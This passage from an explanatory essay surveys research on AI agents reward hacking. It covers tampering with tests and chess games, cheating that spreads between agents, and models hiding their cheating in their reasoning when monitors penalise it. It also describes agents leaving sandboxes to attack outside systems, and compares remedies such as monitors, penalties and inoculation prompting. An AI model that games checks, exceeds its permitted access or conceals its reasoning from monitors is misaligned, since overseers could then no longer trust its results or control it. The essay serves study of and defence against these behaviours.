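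Verifier training also favours cheating on hard tasks. If 15 honest attempts at a question fail and one cheat passes, the group update described earlier gives the cheat a weight of +3.87 and each honest attempt −0.26. On an easier question, where eight of the 15 honest attempts pass, the cheat and each honest success get only +0.88.

### What finished models do

Many studies test models whose training is over. They can show how often a model cheats, but not whether its reward taught it to.

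In a 2025 experiment, Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues asked language models to beat a much stronger chess engine. Some reasoning models tampered with the game instead of trying to win legally. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* cites tampering rates of 88% for OpenAI's o3 and 36% for the earlier o1-preview. The calculation predicts this behavior when an honest win is almost impossible, though nobody rewarded the models for winning during the experiment. Small prompt changes had a large effect in the four scenarios that *Quickly Assessing* tested itself, so neither rate is a fixed property of a model.

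*When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure* gave four models a sorting task under 24 combinations of threats, difficulty and instructions. When the task was impossible, the agents often hacked the tests, sometimes even though the prompt explicitly forbade it, and often admitted they were being dishonest. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. According to Rogero, one of the main findings is that models that don't cheat on the standard tasks may start to cheat on harder versions.

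*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that every model analysed tried to cheat on cybersecurity tests some of the time. More capable models didn't cheat consistently more or less often. A configuration error had made one test impossible, and a model taking it ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. In July 2026, according to Rogero, OpenAI models that had lost one unauthorised channel on an internal system found another, reached the internet and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on their tests.

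The most recent comparison is a public benchmark, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan (2026) on 1 December 2026, that measures how often agents exploit loopholes in 25 scenarios. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both had 4.1%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan's announcement gives a range of 0.7% to 9.5% for five OpenAI and Anthropic models, so its lowest figure differs slightly from TechRadar's.

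Even at the lowest rate, 0.8% of opportunities, an agent that has 100 opportunities to cheat in a day has a 55% chance of cheating at least once. At 4.1%, the chance is 98%.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents learn to cheat from each other. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each session in which a model submitted work as one agent. The agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

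An honest agent therefore had no chance of passing, yet only 7% of agents working alone cheated. The calculation describes an incentive, which a trained model doesn't have to follow. In teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Vaid traced the increase to a statement in the team instructions that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. With that statement, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and weren't given it.

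Seeing a teammate cheat successfully had a larger effect. Of the agents whose shared record included an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly deterred other agents. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Most of these experiments used one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

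The habit partly carried over to other problems. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, where the record was empty, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%.

Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% in the three rounds after the first cheat could spread. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

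Because Vaid assigned the records at random, the experiments show that exposure caused cheating. They don't show an effect of training, because the models' weights never changed. An agent can learn from an accepted cheat both that the system tolerates cheating and how to do it, and the results suggest that both matter. Agents copied the same cheat far more often when the record labelled it "accepted", but most copied it even when it was labelled "rejected".

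### Learning to cheat

*Steering RL Training* describes an experiment in which a small model, Qwen3-4B, was trained on programming problems with a reward for passing the tests. The model could pass without solving a problem by replacing the function that ran the tests. The prompt named this function but didn't point out the loophole. Before training, the model exploited or tried to exploit the loophole in 0.09% of attempts. In every run, it discovered the loophole after 80 to 100 training steps, and after 200 steps it passed by cheating about 79% of the time. In another 14% of cases, it solved the problem but replaced the function anyway. Models trained on the same problems without the loophole cheated about 0% of the time, so the loophole caused the cheating.

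In some runs the model later gave fewer correct answers and more pure cheats. Both earned the same reward, so nothing encouraged the model to keep its ability to solve the problems.

Models don't always learn to cheat so easily. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit. The researchers found it harder than they had expected to get models to cheat through reinforcement learning. They suspect that Qwen 3 models, the family used in *Steering RL Training*, don't readily transfer cheating from one problem to another. Every problem in *Steering RL Training* had the same loophole, which may explain why the model learned to exploit it so quickly.

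A model that learns to cheat may start behaving badly in other ways. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of a model that had learned to reward hack during training. According to Rogero, the model then deceived, disrupted monitoring and sabotaged safety research far more often. Further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

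Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a larger test from August 2026. Researchers deliberately trained a large model on 80 real training environments that models had exploited or that reviewers had found to be exploitable. They then put it in simulated security incidents, with another language model generating the results of its actions. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and to give advice on building bioweapons when a grader would reward it. The same model before this training and several public Claude models misbehaved less in the cybersecurity simulations.

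The comparison with the earlier version shows that the extra training changed the model, but it doesn't fully separate the effect of the loopholes from the effect of more training of any kind. That would require an equally long run on environments without loopholes. Anthropic doesn't present cheating in training as the only cause of misaligned behaviour.

*Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* describes a model trained on examples of minor cheating instead of a faulty reward. After training, the model also cheated successfully much more often on tasks where cheating could do serious harm. This shows that cheating can generalise, but not that a win-or-loss reward would have taught the model to cheat.

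### Better checks

The most direct remedy is a check that cheats can't pass. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that adding hidden tests caught only slightly more cheating in programming tasks, while a language model that read the code was very effective at detecting clear cases. Asking the agent whether it cheated is less reliable. In AISI's tests, models didn't consistently admit to cheating, described it as wrong less than half the time, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning.

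Closing one loophole can also lead an agent to look for another. Rogero notes that when the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, agents tried to get around the block with other commands. The block may still be worthwhile if the remaining routes are harder to find, but less cheating of one kind doesn't prove that there is less cheating overall.

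Anthropic's experience shows how difficult this is at scale. By spring 2026, its teams were producing training environments faster than they could vet them. The company froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults including exploitable rewards, broken tasks and configuration errors. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic believes the clean-up made its models safer, and results from the model trained on 80 exploitable environments indirectly support this. But that model is an extreme case, so the results don't measure how much the clean-up helped.

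A new reward can create a new loophole. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was adding excessive disclaimers and caveats to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. The model had also started writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier version.

### Penalties and concealment

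*Steering RL Training* compared two ways of using a monitor. One subtracts a penalty from the reward of any attempt the monitor flags, and the other, screening, leaves flagged attempts out of the update. With a perfect monitor, the penalty kept cheating at about 0% and screening kept it at 0.9%. Models trained with either method also solved more problems than the models trained without a loophole, which surprised the researchers.

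With screening, flagged cheats were never rewarded, but the model still tampered with the tests in some answers that were correct. Those answers earned the full reward, so the model tampered more often and then cheated a few times.

Real monitors make mistakes. With a monitor that was right 90% of the time, the penalty still left an average cheating rate of 15%, because one of the three runs learned to cheat. The penalty was only as large as the reward for a correct answer, so a flagged cheat earned about zero and an unflagged one kept the full reward. In the run that failed, enough cheats went unflagged that the average reward for cheating rose above the average for all attempts, so the updates reinforced cheating. A larger penalty could have prevented this.

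But larger penalties make false alarms more harmful. Suppose the monitor in the earlier calculation also flags 10% of honest work and applies the same penalty, c. On the hard task, the average reward for honest work is then 0.045 − 0.1c, which beats cheating only if c exceeds about 1.9. At that level both average rewards are negative, so the agent does best by handing in nothing.

Even an inaccurate monitor can reduce cheating. A monitor that read the model's internal activity was right only about 80% of the time during training, yet penalizing what it flagged kept the cheating rate at 0% in every run. A language-model judge was right about half the time but caught roughly 85–95% of cheats. Penalizing what the judge flagged still gave some protection, but when it was used for screening, the models learned to cheat in two of three runs. The judge's many false alarms also made the models worse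 at programming.

An agent penalised for cheating may learn to hide it. As Vaid and Rogero recount, Bowen Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that a monitor could detect cheating by reading a model's reasoning. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the reward and trained the model hard, it kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention in its reasoning. Vaid also cites a 2026 study in which penalising only a model's final output also taught it concealment, which carried over to unfamiliar tasks.

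*Steering RL Training* found weaker signs that models learn to evade detection. In runs where the model learned to cheat, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the start and end of training. In one of these runs, the answers grew much longer, and the judge was known to be less accurate on long answers. There were too few runs to prove that the models were learning to evade detection.

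An agent that conceals its cheating can lower the chance of being caught. If that chance falls from 30% to 10%, the expected reward from cheating becomes 0.54 − 0.1c, and the penalty needed on the hard task rises from about 1.2 to 4.9. A designer who increases the penalty without keeping an independent way to detect cheating may therefore get a lower measured rate of cheating and a less honest agent.

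### An honest way to earn reward

Designers can also increase the reward for honest work. Suppose an honest failure earns 0.4 for partial progress. On the hard task, honest work then averages 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.43, slightly more than the 0.42 for cheating without a penalty. But if a failed cheat that the monitor misses also earns 0.4, cheating averages 0.53 and is again the better choice. Partial credit therefore needs a check that is hard to game, and it can bring back the kind of loophole the boat exploited.

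There is little direct evidence on whether partial credit reduces cheating. *Steering RL Training* gave a small reward for putting code in the right format, but every version of the experiment included that reward, so the results can't show its effect.

The case for removing impossible tasks is stronger. If no honest attempt can pass a task, the agent is rewarded only when it cheats. Anthropic reports that environments where an agent can cheat, or must cheat to succeed, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. It now asks outside testers to confirm that every task has a solution before they run it.

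Real users will still set impossible tasks, so an agent also needs practice at stopping. A designer could reward it for correctly reporting that a task is broken. In the calculation, a reward of 0.45 for such a report would be enough to make reporting a better choice than cheating, even if cheating carried no penalty. But if any report earned the reward, correct or not, the agent would also give up on solvable tasks that it expected to complete less than 45% of the time. Anthropic's pre-release checks now include a test that has no permitted solution. This measures whether a model stops, but doesn't itself teach the model to stop.

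Agents were also less likely to copy an accepted cheat when Vaid added a note to the record saying that the test was faulty. The share that copied it fell from 86% to 44% for one model and from 61% to 32% for another, but only from 95% to 81% for a third.

### Telling the model whether cheating is allowed

Telling a trained model not to cheat has had mixed results. In a 2025 test by the evaluation group METR, which Rogero reproduces, a model cheated in 80% of attempts both with and without "Please do not cheat" in the prompt. Asking it not to reward hack lowered the rate to 70%, and asking it to use only the methods the designer probably intended raised it to 95%. Warnings from other agents worked better in Vaid's networks, where 12% of agents cheated after three rounds with warnings and 30% without them. But once the record had labelled a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite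 a warning.

In inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during training that exploiting loopholes is allowed, then removes this permission when training ends. The aim is for the model to learn to cheat when someone permits it, rather than to break rules in general. Rogero describes it as one of the more successful remedies in Anthropic's November 2025 study, where the main concern was that cheating would spread to deception and sabotage.

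It was less successful at preventing cheating itself. In *Steering RL Training*, models trained with these prompts cheated little in some runs once the permission was removed, but in others they cheated almost as much as models trained with no remedy. The most protective prompt also reduced programming performance the most. The two results are compatible, because *Steering RL Training* didn't measure whether the prompts prevented other kinds of bad behaviour. Rogero also cites 2026 research showing that common remedies can hide such behaviour until a particular context triggers it. A model that behaves well without the permission therefore still needs testing in situations that resemble its training.
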